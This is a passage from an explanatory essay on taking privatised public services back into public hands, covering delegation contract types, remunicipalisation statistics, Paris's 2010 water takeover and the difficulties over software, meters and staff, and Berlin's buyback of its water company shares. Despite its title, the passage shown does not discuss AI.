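# Taking back privatised public services, and what it shows about revoking delegation to AI

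## What does taking back a delegated service mean, and how common is it?

Remunicipalisation is the return of a local service, such as water supply or refuse collection, from private to public operation or ownership. The wider term, reversed privatisation, also covers national services and assets that a central government takes back. Both follow an earlier delegation, in which a public body handed the running of a function to an outside provider but stayed responsible for it. The best-known cases are Paris, which took back its water service in 2010, and Berlin, which did so in 2012–2013. There are hundreds of smaller cases, most of them unremarkable. In every case, the practical question is what it takes for a public body to take back a function it has handed over.

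A good part of the answer lies in what the public body gave away at the start.

### Forms of delegation

Consultants and development banks usually rank forms of delegation by how much they involve the private sector. KPMG's *Remunicipalisation of Water Utilities* reproduces the World Bank's version of this scale. The English water companies' trade association published the review while the Labour party was proposing to nationalise the companies. The main steps of the scale are shown below.

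| Form | Assets | Staff | Operating data | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service or management contract | Public body | Company, for the contracted task | Each side has records of its own work | Public body charges users and pays the company a fee |
| Lease contract | Public body owns and funds the main assets | Company, often after a transfer or secondment | Company keeps the asset register and manuals | Company charges users and passes on a rent or surcharge |
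| Concession | Company invests; the essential assets pass to the public body at the end | Company | Company, subject to any duty to hand over | Company, over the contract's life |
| Part-sale | Jointly owned company | Jointly owned company | Jointly owned company | Jointly owned company; shareholders divide the profit |
| Full sale | Company | Company | Company, apart from what a regulator makes it publish | Company |

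A public body gives up the least under a service or management contract. Most American water "partnerships" are close to this end of the scale. The Water Partnership Council's *Establishing Public-Private Partnerships for Water and Wastewater Systems* (2003), a handbook from the operating companies' trade body, argues that they are not privatisation, because the town sets the rates and owns the works, which the company operates and maintains.

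Under a lease contract (in French, *affermage*), the company takes on more responsibility. It is paid from users' bills, employs the workforce and pays for maintenance and some replacement, while the public body still finances new investment. The World Bank's *Leases and Affermage Contracts* gives a typical term of 8 to 15 years and distinguishes two versions by who bears the loss when customers do not pay. In a lease proper, the company owes a fixed rent whatever it collects. In an affermage, it keeps its own fee out of the receipts and passes a surcharge to the public body, which therefore bears most of any shortfall. The operator also maintains the asset register and the operating manuals, which whoever resumes the service will need.

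Under a concession, the company also pays for the investments and needs time to recover the cost from users. French law caps water, sewerage and waste contracts at twenty years unless the local executive justifies a longer term. *Les délégations de gestion de services publics locaux* (2024), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, nevertheless describes delegations that amendments had extended to thirty, forty or fifty years.

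When a French contract ends, the rule of return assets (*biens de retour*) determines which property, such as pipes and plant, must pass to the public body. Under the French code, assets that the company has written off during the contract come back free of charge (French Business Law, *Article L3132-5*). The rule doesn't normally cover a third party's property. In July 2025, however, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, extended it to such property if it serves the concession exclusively and the third party's owners or directors have close ties to the concessionaire's, according to the law firm Rivière Avocats (2025).

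A separate rule covers data. French Business Law's *Article L3131-2* requires a concessionaire to supply the databases essential to the service in an open, reusable format. For contracts put out to tender before a law of October 2016, the company has to hand over the data only to prepare the contract's renewal. On its face, that limit is awkward for a city that does not intend to renew.

Unlike a contract, a sale of shares does not expire. In a part-sale, the public body may keep a majority. According to KPMG, Berlin kept 50.1% of its water company and Budapest kept about 75%. England and Wales fully privatised their water companies in 1989. These companies own the networks outright and hold licences with no end date, which the state can normally withdraw only with at least 25 years' notice. KPMG calls this model unusual internationally, and none of the four returns to public control it reviewed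 started from this model.

### Ways back

Waiting for the contract to expire is usually the cheapest way to take back a service, because the company has no remaining years of profit to claim for and the public body can decline to renew. Termination ends the contract early and tends to bring a dispute over compensation. If the service was originally sold, the usual route is a buyback, in which the public body purchases the provider's shares or assets. Expropriation transfers ownership by law without the owner's consent. Sometimes the provider leaves before the public body acts. The Transnational Institute reports that 54 privately run elder-care centres in Denmark went bankrupt from 2013 onwards, after which many councils reconsidered how they tendered such services.

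*Mapping Remunicipalisation* (Cumbers, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) sorts 1,023 returns of services to public hands by route. In 571 cases the contract expired, and in 172 it was terminated. In 45 the provider withdrew, in 38 it sold its shares to the public side, and in 24 the state expropriated it after a referendum or government decision. Another 35 returns had been decided but not yet carried out, and the remaining 138 have no route given. Excluding these last two groups, expiry accounts for about 67% of returns and termination for 20%. The list's 2017 edition gives almost the same shares (68% and 21%), but this is weak confirmation because the later list was built from the earlier one.

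So most public bodies that took a service back did it by letting the contract expire. Cumbers and colleagues, who favour public ownership, infer from this that most returns result from routine management in local government rather than popular campaigns. They add that this needs more research, and that even quiet decisions have a local political context.

### How many cases there are

Nobody collects official figures. The known totals come from the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation in Amsterdam, which began listing water cases in 2007 and later added other services. *Reclaiming Public Services* (Kishimoto and Petitjean, 2017) published the first list to cover many sectors, with 835 cases since 2000. *Easier said than done* (Albalate, Bel and Reeves, 2019), which uses the list for statistical analysis, counts 834 decisions to take a service back in 44 countries.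 Germany has 346, France 152, the United States 67, the United Kingdom 64 and Spain 56. Water accounts for 269 of the total. Some authorities had not yet acted on their decisions when they were counted.

The list has since more than doubled. In its survey, the Transnational Institute had counted 1,408 cases by late 2019 (Kishimoto, Steinfort and Petitjean, eds., 2020). It then turned the list into an online database, Public Futures, which it runs with the University of Glasgow. The latest count is 1,824 cases in 78 countries, which Cumbers, Paul and colleagues extracted in January 2025 for *Remunicipalisation and the prospects for more equitable place-based development* (2026).

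| Date of count | All cases | Local services returned | New public services | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 835 | 692 | 143 | – |
| October 2019 | 1,408 | 924 | 484 | – |
| February 2022 | 1,561 | 1,023 | 488 | 50 renationalisations |
| January 2025 | 1,824 | 1,105 | 605 | 69 renationalisations, 45 community-run services |

The headline total is therefore a poor measure of how often governments take services back. A third of the latest entries are new services that a municipality created. In the United States, 140 of the 144 telecommunications cases are new public enterprises, mostly broadband networks in places that private firms had neglected. Another 44 entries are municipal pharmacies in Chile. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of local returns grew by only 82, and some of those may be older cases reported late. In the 2022 report, the number of cases implemented per year peaked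 in 2016.

The counts also depend on who collects the cases. The 2017 report thanks public-service unions in Spain, Portugal, Turkey, Albania and elsewhere, along with a few municipalities and companies, for help in finding nearly 100 new cases. The publishers of the 2020 survey include Public Services International (a global union federation), national unions from Canada to Norway, and the British campaign group We Own It. Its introduction states openly that it aims to promote public ownership. Anyone can submit a case to Public Futures through a web form, and researchers at the Transnational Institute then check it against reports, press releases and news coverage. That checking should keep out invented cases, but it doesn't add cases that no activist noticed or make up for gaps in countries where the network has few members. Cumbers and colleagues, one of whom works at the institute, acknowledge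 that the data do not suit systematic or advanced statistical analysis.

Clifton, Warner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Re-municipalization of public services* that a longer list of cases does not prove a rising trend, because more people looking for cases will find more. They also object that the 2017 list mixed returns with new services and with contracts awarded to other municipalities or to cooperatives. The 2020 survey partly answered these criticisms. Its editors left out renationalisations and reported new services separately, though they kept a small number of companies with some private shareholders. The first objection is harder and still stands, because answering it requires a different kind of data.

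### Renewals, and movement in both directions

A count of services taken back means little without a count of the contracts that public bodies kept, and most countries don't have the second count. France has a long tradition of delegation, and since 2019 it has required a national observatory to record new delegations. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found that the rule had not yet had any effect, and that figures on the number, value and duration of delegations were largely missing outside water, sewerage and waste.

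The most quoted renewal rate comes from the Water Partnership Council, an industry group, which used data from the trade publication *Public Works Financing*. Of 489 American water and wastewater partnerships that came up for renewal between 1998 and 2001, 91% continued. The parties renewed 75% by negotiation and 16% after a competition. Another 8%, or about 39 contracts in four years, ended without renewal. KPMG later cited the 91% as evidence that cities such as Paris and Berlin are exceptions.

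The council's handbook presents the figure under the heading "Those Who Try It Like It". Some towns may have renewed because they were satisfied, but three-quarters did so without asking for rival bids, and a town that no longer employs anyone who can run a treatment plant may sign again because it has no alternative. The rate also counts towns that reopened the contract to competition and may have changed company, so it is better evidence that towns kept contracting out than that they kept the same contractor. French evidence gives some reason to suspect that towns depend on their contractors. The Cour des comptes reports that in 2022 and 2023 tenders for local concessions drew slightly fewer than two bids on average and a single bid in more than a third of cases, and that incumbents had the advantage of knowing the service from the inside. None of this makes the 91% wrong, but it comes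 from one country and one industry, is more than twenty years old, and concerns contracts under which the town had kept its assets, which should have made leaving comparatively easy.

Better evidence comes from surveys run roughly every five years since 1982 by the International City/County Management Association, the professional body of American local government managers. They ask how each government delivers about 65 to 70 services, from policing to vehicle towing. Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner matched each government's answers across successive rounds to track services moving into and out of contracts. According to Clifton and colleagues' summary of the series, services brought back in-house made up 18% of all service delivery between 1997 and 2002, 12% between 2002 and 2007, and 10–11% since. *Insourcing and outsourcing*, by Warner and Hefetz, found that between 2002 and 2007 services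 were brought back in-house about as often as they were newly contracted out.

*Lessons Learned from ICMA's Alternative Service Delivery Surveys* (Warner, 2017) reports that from 2007 to 2012, governments kept 49% of services public and 30% under contract, brought 10% back into public hands, and contracted out 11% for the first time. Fully contracted services fell from 33.4% of provision in 1997 to 17.6% in 2002, then returned to 33.1% by 2012. The set of responding governments changed between surveys, so the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, but there appears to have been no lasting retreat from contracting. Clifton and colleagues interpret the pattern as ordinary market management, in which officials drop contracts that disappoint and try new ones where a market has appeared.

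There is less data for Europe, but it shows a similar pattern. Clifton and colleagues report that when twenty Dutch municipalities changed how they delivered twelve services between 2010 and 2018, 54% of the changes were towards outside production and 46% towards in-house production. In German refuse collection, switching of any kind fell from 10% in 2003–2009 to 5% in 2009–2015.

The surveys imply far more reversals than the campaigners' lists record. At the American rate for 2007–2012, a county with forty services would bring four of them back in five years, yet the 2017 dataset has only 67 cases for the whole United States since 2000. Part of the gap arises because the surveys also count services taken back from neighbouring governments, although reversals are twice as common where the contractor is a for-profit firm. The rest is probably because routine reversals, such as a manager letting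 a towing contract lapse, don't make the news the way a city recovering its waterworks does. Case studies heavily favour the more visible reversals, and Paris and Berlin are the most studied.

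## How did Paris take back its water, and what had it lost in the meantime?

Paris took back its water in the most common way, by letting its contracts expire. On 1 January 2010 a single municipal operator, Eau de Paris, took charge of the whole service, from the springs to billing. The water kept flowing and the bills went out on schedule. But for at least the next eighteen months, Eau de Paris produced those bills on computer systems belonging to the two companies it had replaced, because the city had none of its own.

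The fullest account of the handover is *L'eau à Paris retour vers le public* (Sinaï, 2013), which Eau de Paris commissioned and published. It gives the public operator's side of the dispute, although Agnès Sinaï, an environmental journalist, acknowledges several of the operator's mistakes. Two academic studies provide a check on it. *La remunicipalisation de l'eau à Paris* (Bauby and Similie, 2013) draws on about ten interviews with people who had been responsible for the service. *L'eau à Paris, les simulacres du politique* (Lorrain, 2014) argues that the companies had done their job well and that the city replaced them for political reasons. The main source for the companies' arguments during the handover is Sinaï's summary, in the book their opponent commissioned.

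### A service in several hands

Until 1984 a municipal department produced the water and ran the pipes. The Compagnie Générale des Eaux, now Veolia, had handled the billing since 1860. When the billing contract ran out in 1984, the mayor, Jacques Chirac, chose to delegate far more of the service. The city had neglected the network, which was losing about 22% of its water, and repairs would be expensive. On 20 December the city signed two 25-year lease contracts. One gave the right bank of the Seine, with about two-thirds of the consumers, to a Générale subsidiary. The other gave the left bank to a subsidiary of Générale's rival, Lyonnaise des Eaux, now Suez. The city hoped that competition between the two companies would speed up the repairs, though according to Lorrain it awarded both contracts without a tender.

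In 1987 the city moved production into a new company, SAGEP, and kept 70% of the shares. The two distributors took 14% each, and municipal bodies held the remaining 2%. From then on the service looked like this:

| Function | Operator | Arrangement | Due to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing water and carrying it to the city | SAGEP | Concession | 2011 |
| Distribution, right bank | Compagnie des Eaux de Paris (Veolia) | Lease contract | 31 December 2009 |
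| Distribution, left bank | Eau et Force – Parisienne des Eaux (Suez) | Lease contract | 31 December 2009 |
| Billing | Générale for both banks until 2003, then each distributor for its own | Part of the leases | 31 December 2009 |
| Water testing | CRECEP, the city's laboratory | Municipal | – |

Paris gave SAGEP the job of checking the distributors' work, though two of SAGEP's shareholders were those same distributors. Lorrain writes that SAGEP did the job feebly. Meanwhile, the city administration gradually lost its own expertise. Bauby and Similie report that when a new left-wing majority took office in 2001, it found one engineer and one secretary overseeing the water supply of more than two million people.

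By then auditors had begun to show how little the city could find out about its water service. In September 2000 the regional audit chamber wrote to the mayor about the right-bank company's accounts, which left out the financial income the company earned from the service and did not show how much renewal work it had done. Nobody could therefore check whether the money it set aside for new pipes was spent on them. In December 2003 the Cour des comptes reported that the gap between the money set aside and the work done was growing.

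In a June 2003 report quoted by Sinaï, the city's own inspectorate traced part of the problem to the municipal water department's failure to survey the condition of the network before handing it over. Without that baseline, the city could not set precise targets for repairs or judge afterwards what the companies had achieved and what remained to be done.

### Renegotiating before leaving

The new mayor, the Socialist Bertrand Delanoë, could not end the leases early without paying penalties, so the city used a clause that allowed renegotiation during the contract. Under amendments signed at the end of 2003, the companies had to invest an extra €163 million by 2009 and replace every remaining lead connection (the short pipe between the main and a building) before the contracts ended. The legal deadline for replacing the lead connections was 2013. In return, by one account, the companies got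 a 9% price rise.

The city also moved the job of monitoring the distributors from SAGEP to its own administration, created new posts there, and set up a separate budget for water. Bauby and Similie use a separate term for this recovery of the supervisory role, *re-publicisation*, and date it from 2001. In their account, the city relearned how to supervise the service before it decided to run it.

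In one respect, though, the renegotiation made leaving harder. It allowed the companies to fit the water meters with radio transmitters for remote reading, and each company developed its own technology with no duty to coordinate with the other. The amendments set some conditions for the end of the contracts but left open what would happen to the companies' software, which the city would need six years later.

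Preparations for the contracts' expiry began before anyone had decided what would follow. In late 2005 SAGEP, whose concession was also nearing its end, decided to study its own future, and over the following months its staff used interviews and workshops to work out what a public water operator should look like. In 2006 the city commissioned outside studies, including one on how to leave the contracts and transfer staff and money, and another that compared possible forms of management, using seven French cities, Stockholm and Munich as reference points. In March 2007 the two distributors sold their shares in SAGEP to the Caisse des dépôts, a public financial institution, giving up their seats on the board of the company that had once supervised them.

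### The pledge, the vote and the court

On 5 November 2007, four months before the municipal elections, Delanoë announced that if re-elected he would not renew the leases and would hand the whole service to one public operator. Only weeks earlier, contacts close to the mayor had assured the companies that their leases would be renewed on new terms, according to Lorrain, who cites an interview with an aide to the relevant deputy mayor.

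Accounts differ on what had changed. Lobina, Weghmann and Nicke (2021) list price rises that investment did not justify, opaque finances and the difficulty of getting what the city wanted through renegotiation. Their study, *Water remunicipalisation in Paris, France and Berlin, Germany*, was written for the city of Barcelona and the European association of public water operators. Lorrain finds no failure by the companies that would explain the change, and argues that the mayor needed the Greens and the Communists to win. Bauby and Similie also put politics first, noting that water was one of the few subjects on which the three coalition parties could agree, though some Socialist councillors, officials and engineers were reluctant. The two explanations are compatible. Most of the complaints were several years old by 2007, but an election was now due shortly before the contracts expired.

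Delanoë won in March 2008, and on 24 November the council voted not to renew the private contracts. It created Eau de Paris as a *régie* with legal personality, a public body that has its own board, budget and director but answers to the city. The opposition complained that councillors had received the preparatory studies only two days before the meeting and had never debated the alternatives.

Two opposition councillors challenged the decision in the Paris administrative court in January 2009. They argued that the council had voted without proper information, that European law required a competitive tender, and that the planned buyout of SAGEP's minority shareholders was unlawful. The court rejected all three arguments in May 2010. It held that local authorities are free to run their own services and need no tender to entrust one to a body under their close control. Nobody appealed. Eau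 de Paris had already been running the service for almost five months when the court ruled, so the city had taken it over without knowing whether the council's vote would stand.

The new operator absorbed production first, on 1 May 2009, and the legal side of this went smoothly because the city controlled both parties. It bought out SAGEP's remaining shareholders and gave all the shares to Eau de Paris, which dissolved the company and inherited its property, contracts and lawsuits in one block. Creditors had a month to object, and none did. (SAGEP had itself taken the name Eau de Paris in 2007, which makes some documents from the period confusing.)

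Distribution was much harder. The city had no control over the two companies, and for most of 2008 they did not believe the city would go through with its plan. François Leblanc, then deputy director-general of Eau de Paris, told Sinaï that as late as October and November 2008 the companies were bringing lawyers to working meetings and still expected the city to back down. They began to discuss practical arrangements seriously only after that.

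### Billing on the old companies' computers

Paris had about 94,000 water accounts, few for its size, because most contracts are with whole buildings. The operator still needed software to read meters, issue bills, record payments, answer complaints and track repairs on some 2,000 kilometres of pipe.

The city saw this difficulty early, and in 2007 it sent consultants to examine the companies' systems. They established how many applications there were and how varied they were, but could not understand them in detail. The two companies' systems were incompatible. Each parent group ran its own system centrally, sometimes through subcontractors, and stored the Paris data alongside the data of other towns it served, so there was in effect no separate Paris system to hand over.

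From spring 2008 the two sides argued over whether the rule of return assets applied to the software. The city maintained that it could not run the service without the software, so the companies had to return it free of charge and in working order. The companies replied that their parent groups had developed these tools at their own expense and for their own use. They pointed to the many French towns that had switched between Veolia and Suez, where the incoming company already had a system and needed only the data. On this view, Eau de Paris should get its own system.

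The contracts, drafted in the early 1980s, contained almost nothing about computers, so they could not settle the matter. The companies' argument had some force as a description of normal practice. That practice let a town switch between the two large water companies easily enough, but a town that wanted to run the service itself had to start from nothing.

At the end of 2008, after months of meetings with consultants and business lawyers, the parties reached a compromise. Each company would separate out the Paris data and adapt its software, then let Eau de Paris staff use its system for a limited time while Eau de Paris bought its own. Neither company was willing to sign a formal agreement, so the compromise remained verbal until the parties negotiated transitional service contracts in the first half of 2009.

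Under these contracts, the companies provided software and also continued to print and post the bills, host the customer websites and answer the telephone. Technicians had to link Eau de Paris to the computing centres of Veolia and Suez, and to the French Treasury, which had to process customers' payments from 1 January 2010. The contracts ran for 18 months on the left bank, until 30 June 2011, and for 21 months on the right, until 30 September 2011.

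It is hard to say how much the city overpaid for this. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. François Leblanc* (2021), the record of a hearing before a parliamentary inquiry, Leblanc testified under oath that the price was probably exorbitant, since nothing existed to justify it. Leblanc is an interested party, though he had also worked for Générale for about fifteen years. The bargaining position alone makes his claim plausible, because Eau de Paris had to start billing on a fixed date and only one supplier on each bank could make that possible.

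When Eau de Paris bought a new billing system, it still depended on the same small group of suppliers. According to Henri Coing, who represented a consumer association on its board, the tender drew three bids, two of them from the outgoing distributors. Water billing software is a specialised product, and in France the firms that run water services also dominate the market for it.

The new system replaced two incompatible ones. It went live on the left bank on 1 July 2011 and on the right bank on 1 October, after Eau de Paris had begun training more than 400 users. Eau de Paris opened its own call centre on the same dates, with sixteen advisers, many of whom had worked on temporary contracts in the companies' call centres. Other systems took longer. The personnel records system was still being built in 2013, and in the meantime Eau de Paris worked with data from the old companies.

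### The people who did not transfer

On 1 January 2010, 228 employees moved to Eau de Paris, 155 from the Veolia subsidiary and 73 from the Suez one. Sinaï gives inconsistent totals for the companies' Paris workforce, so the share that moved is unclear. The great majority of those who moved were technicians, supervisors and manual or clerical workers. Eau de Paris placed 162 of them in distribution and only two in engineering.

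By the book's own table, 25 of the 228 transferred employees held the grade of *cadre*, which covers managers and professional staff. Sinaï's statement that they came almost entirely without their managers therefore needs some qualification, though hardly any of the 25 were senior and the Suez subsidiary sent no senior managers. The grade may also overstate their experience, since the Veolia subsidiary promoted some employees to it within weeks of the transfer.

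The main reason was that the companies' engineers, accountants and computer staff mostly served several contracts across the region and spent only part of their time on Paris. French labour law requires such employees to consent to a transfer, and many managers preferred another post within their group. Eau de Paris negotiated for months over agreements that would have required a company to replace anyone it moved away before the handover with someone equally skilled. The companies never signed those either, and they made no arrangements for passing on what the departing staff knew.

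As a result, Eau de Paris had to recruit technical managers who had no particular knowledge of the Paris network. Sinaï calls this a significant loss of knowledge and skill, because people learn a network mainly by operating it. The book blames the companies for most of this, but says Eau de Paris perhaps did not try hard enough to recruit their managers, since it already had those from SAGEP.

Pascal Bernard, head of human resources at the time, told Sinaï that Suez was reluctant at first but then cooperated loyally, whereas Veolia released information a little at a time. Eau de Paris learned about some Veolia employees' working hours and individual benefits only after those employees had joined. It also expected both companies to hand over the money they had set aside for leave the staff had already earned. Suez's subsidiary paid what it thought it owed, but Veolia's paid nothing and said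 it had settled with the employees directly.

The city had more success with the employees. The companies' staff earned about 10% more than SAGEP's in bonuses and benefits, which could have caused resentment between colleagues doing the same job. Management opened talks early in 2009, a year before the law required it, and persuaded SAGEP's unions to let the two companies' unions take part. About fifty meetings followed between September and December. On 18 December, two weeks before the transfer, thirteen of the fifteen unions signed a first agreement on pay, hours and pensions, and the other two abstained. Aligning employment terms raised the wage bill, and in 2013 the parties were still negotiating bonuses for dirty and dangerous work.

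### Meters the city owned but could not use

The remote-read meters were the longest-running problem. Under the 2003 amendments they were return assets, and the city had to pay the companies the part of their value that had not yet been written off. This came to €17.6 million for the meters and reading equipment. Leblanc told the parliamentary inquiry that Eau de Paris had no way to verify the figure.

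Veolia and Suez nevertheless argued that the equipment was their own property. Eau de Paris negotiated an agreement to buy it, but then found that it could not operate the equipment, because the transmitters worked only with the companies' computer systems and staff. It therefore hired the companies, without competitive tendering, to run and maintain the network.

Bauby and Similie write that the city had brought this work fully in-house by October 2011, but Sinaï's later and more detailed book contradicts them. It reports that in mid-2013 the companies were still refusing to hand over supervision of the system, and had warned that the newer devices would lose some functions if the city ran them itself. Sinaï believes the companies were holding out for a further payment. Since the book otherwise presents the transition as complete, its account of an unfinished dispute is probably more reliable.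 Leblanc added in 2021 that joining the two incompatible networks later cost Eau de Paris still more.

### Lead pipes and missing records

The lead connections are a smaller matter, but they show what it meant to depend on the companies' records. In their reports for 2009, the companies declared that almost all the lead had gone. The Suez subsidiary listed 82 connections still to replace and the Veolia subsidiary 364, which they attributed to owners who had refused the work, buildings in danger of collapse, private roads and similar obstacles. When Eau de Paris crews began opening up the network in 2010, their findings did not match the lists. A new survey in 2012–2013 put the likely number at nearly 1,500, more than three times the declared total. Sinaï concludes that the companies had left the most difficult and expensive cases to their successor.

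Lorrain, by contrast, writes that the companies had removed all 66,000 lead connections by the end of 2009. That cannot be quite right, since the companies themselves reported 446 exceptions. But the two accounts are closer than they look, because even if 1,500 remained, the companies had removed about 98% of the connections ahead of the legal deadline. The city had no way of finding out about the other 2% before it became responsible for them.

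Lorrain points out that the companies had built a database of the whole network, recording the condition of each part, past repairs and planned maintenance. They had also cut leakage from over 20% to about 3.5%. Sinaï does not dispute this, though Eau de Paris calculates that the timing of bills understated leakage by somewhat under one percentage point. By 2009 the Paris network was better understood than it had been in 1984, but the knowledge was in the companies' systems and with the engineers who stayed with them.

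François Poupard, who was running Eau de Paris in 2013, told Sinaï that the companies "left with the keys, the lists." Leblanc testified that the inventories Eau de Paris received were generally incomplete. Its staff had to collect much of the missing information themselves, and they never obtained some of it, because data stopped circulating once the companies' systems went out of use. The companies did not pass on their investment programmes either.

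### A failure of the city's own

The accounting trouble came mostly from the move to public-sector rules and had little to do with Veolia or Suez. SAGEP had kept its books under private-sector rules. As a public body, Eau de Paris had to follow public accounting, under which one official orders a payment and a separate public accountant checks and makes it. It also had to apply the full code on public purchasing. Both changes took effect on 1 May 2009, eight months before Eau de Paris took over distribution.

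SAGEP's managers knew their old software could not cope, and in June 2008 they decided to buy a replacement. Other public bodies used the product they chose, but nobody managed to configure it for Eau de Paris. The accounting office had four people until November 2009, and staff trained in public accounting were hard to find at short notice. Invoices piled up unpaid well beyond the legal time limit. Some weaker suppliers got into serious difficulty, and many disputes ended in legal proceedings.

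Eau de Paris audited its payment process, reorganised its purchasing and launched a second tender. The new software went into use on 1 January 2013, and by that summer Eau de Paris was generally paying within the required thirty days. Leblanc later cited the delays and the missing investment programmes as reasons it had invested less than intended in its first two years.

Some of this difficulty came from the legal form the city had chosen and the speed of the change, rather than from obstruction. Lorrain notes that the new body also went through three directors-general in three years.

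### Why the service kept running

Lorrain describes the change of operator as quick and without drama. That was accurate for customers, because several things kept them from seeing the four years of argument over software and meters.

The expiry date helped the city because the leases ended on 31 December 2009 whatever the companies thought of the decision. Once they accepted that the mayor meant it, their best remaining option was to sell transitional services. But the date also worked against the city, which had to keep water running every day and bills going out every quarter. Sinaï acknowledges that this need for continuity led Eau de Paris to give way on many points and to hire the old companies without competition.

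SAGEP probably mattered more. At the end of 2009 Eau de Paris had 543 employees, nearly all of them from SAGEP and 55 from the city's laboratory, so the 228 newcomers joined a working organisation with more than twice as many people. It had managers, engineers and a personnel department, and had been carrying out large works on the water system for two decades. Most of SAGEP's original staff had come from the old municipal water department. SAGEP had never billed the public, run a call centre, managed the local distribution pipes or kept public accounts, and these were also the areas where the handover went worst.

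Chirac's administration created SAGEP as part of the same reform that brought in the two companies, and nobody designed it as a way to return the service to public control. Lorrain reports that some observers believed the companies hoped to increase their stakes gradually and take over production too. Lorrain also says that SAGEP's managers, who came from the city's service, insisted on their independence. If the companies had succeeded, Paris would still have had the legal right to leave in 2009, but almost no organisation to take over the service.

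Finally, the city had time to prepare and used much of it. It had been rebuilding its supervision since 2001 and studying the end of the contracts since 2006. The mayor made his pledge almost 26 months before the contracts expired, and the council voted 13 months before. Leblanc, who had been through private-sector takeovers and found this one comparable, told the inquiry that the main lesson was to prepare staff and knowledge of the processes very early. Early preparation was not enough to solve the software problem. The city had identified it by 2007, more than two years ahead, but by then it could only ask for what it needed, because the contracts did not oblige the companies to provide it.

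## Why did Berlin have to buy back its water company, and what did it pay?

Paris could wait for its leases to run out, but Berlin had sold shares in its water company, so it had to buy them back or find legal grounds for undoing the sale. It chose to buy them back, paying €618 million for the German energy group RWE's share in 2012 and €590 million for Veolia's in 2013. The water company is still repaying the debt.

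Most of the evidence comes from the parliament and government (the Senate) of Berlin, which is both a city and a federal state. The fullest account is the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Bericht des Sonderausschusses „Wasserverträge“* (2013), a parliamentary committee's report on the water contracts. It sets out both sides' arguments at length, but the governing Social Democrats (SPD) and Christian Democrats (CDU), who had just approved the first purchase, adopted it against the votes of the Greens, the Left and the Pirate Party.

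### What the city sold in 1999

In the 1990s Berlin was short of money, and many of its politicians expected privatisation to repair the budget. In June 1999 the city agreed to sell 49.9% of its water company, Berliner Wasserbetriebe, to RWE and Vivendi (whose water business later became Veolia) for DM 3.3 billion, or about €1.7 billion. Klaus Lederer, a Left deputy who later sat on the parliamentary committee, recalls in *Die Teilprivatisierung der Berliner Wasserbetriebe* that the sale was long considered a model public-private partnership.

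The water company remained a public-law institution, a form of public body that can levy charges. The city and the investors placed a new holding company above it. The city owned 50.1% of the holding company, and a joint company belonging to RWE and Vivendi owned the other 49.9%, giving each investor an indirect share of 24.95%.

The city's majority stake did not give it control of daily management. The city proposed two of the water company's four board members, and the investors, RWE and Vivendi, proposed the other two. A committee with one member from each of the three nominated the chair, by simple majority if it could not agree. The chair had a casting vote, so the two investors could always make one of their own nominees chair and win any tied vote on the board.

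The city kept more power at the levels above management. A senator chaired the supervisory board and could object to any of its resolutions, and an assembly made up entirely of senators then decided the matter. In practice, the city could block major decisions while the investors ran the business. Rainer Heinrich, of the campaign group Berliner Wassertisch ("Berlin water round table"), told the committee that the business press had valued these management rights at about DM 1 billion (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2012).

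One of the city's safeguards weakened within a few years. The holding could give the water company instructions only with the approval of a special committee on which the city had a majority. In 2003 the partners merged the two boards, so the same people now ran both the holding and the water company and had little need to issue instructions that required the committee's approval. Parliament's research service argued that the merger had strengthened the city's influence, because the public company's board had taken over the holding's. Lederer rejected this argument when the deputies discussed it, and had months earlier mocked the idea of a committee approving instructions that managers gave themselves.

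### The assured return

The investors' profit depended on the interest rate set under the pricing rules. Water charges had to cover the company's costs, and the law counted imputed interest on the company's capital as a cost, so customers paid it whether or not the company owed it to a bank. A higher rate therefore raised both charges and profit. In the water company's worked example for 2024, one extra percentage point adds €12 million a year to the cost of drinking water alone, before tax.

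The 1999 law fixed the rate at the average yield on ten-year German government bonds over the previous twenty years, plus two percentage points. It also let the company keep the gains from lasting efficiency improvements for three years before passing them on to customers. On 21 October 1999, eight days before the sale closed, Berlin's constitutional court struck down both the two-point supplement and the efficiency rule. The court held that these burdened customers out of proportion to their purpose of encouraging efficiency.

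The investors had protected themselves against such a ruling. Clause 23.7 of the framework contract (*Konsortialvertrag*), signed four months earlier, applied if a constitutional court annulled the pricing rule and the water company lost money as a result. It worked in three steps:

1. The city had to look for ways to make good the whole loss, together with the water company and the holding. These could include a change in the law or savings in the business.
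2. If a loss remained because the city had failed to take a step open to it, the city owed the investors their missing profit.
3. The city would pay this out of its own share of the water company's profit and, if that was too little, would make up the difference itself.

Parliament rewrote the pricing law in 2003 to satisfy the clause. The new version made the average bond yield the minimum rate and let the Senate set a higher one each year. For 2011, the Senate calculated a twenty-year average yield of 5.09%, rounded it up to a minimum of 5.1%, and found that conservative investments had returned up to 8%. It then chose 7.1%, exactly two points above the minimum, and noted that at this rate the city would owe the investors no compensation.

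The new law had therefore restored the supplement under another description, and the constitutional court accepted the law in 2010. When deputies asked what justified the two percentage points, the finance state secretary, Margaretha Sudhof, said that Berlin paid about half a point more than the federal government to borrow. She had no criteria for judging the other one and a half points.

Because of the clause, the city also could not cut prices and wait for the investors to lose interest. If it set a lower rate, it would have to pay them the difference. As Lederer told the committee, Berliners could pay the profits either as water customers or as taxpayers.

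### Secret contracts and a referendum

The public could not read the contracts for more than ten years because the framework contract included a confidentiality clause. The Berliner Wassertisch collected signatures for a referendum under the slogan "End the secret contracts – we Berliners want our water back". The main contracts had already been online for three months when Berlin voted on 13 February 2011. The proposal passed with 666,235 votes in favour, according to the Wassertisch's own press release, *Contract Renegotiation at the Berliner Wassertriebe*.

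The law that voters approved required the city to publish all contracts, resolutions and side agreements connected with the sale, and required parliament to examine them in public with the help of independent experts. Despite the second half of the slogan, it did not oblige anyone to buy back a share or cancel a contract. The campaigners nevertheless predicted in their release that the vote would lead the two companies to withdraw. The governing coalition had separately committed to returning the water company to public ownership, though "not at any price", one of its deputies said.

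The Senate published the documents in the official gazette in February 2012 and declared them complete "to the best of our knowledge". Heinrich disputed this, saying that a table of the investors' expected profits up to 2028 was still secret. If Heinrich was right, the partners had planned in 1999 for a partnership of almost thirty years, and the referendum came less than halfway through that period.

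Parliament set up its special committee in December 2011, and the committee held sixteen public sessions over the following year. By then all parties agreed that the 1999 arrangement had turned out badly for the city, so they argued mostly about how to get out of it.

### Void the contracts or buy the shares?

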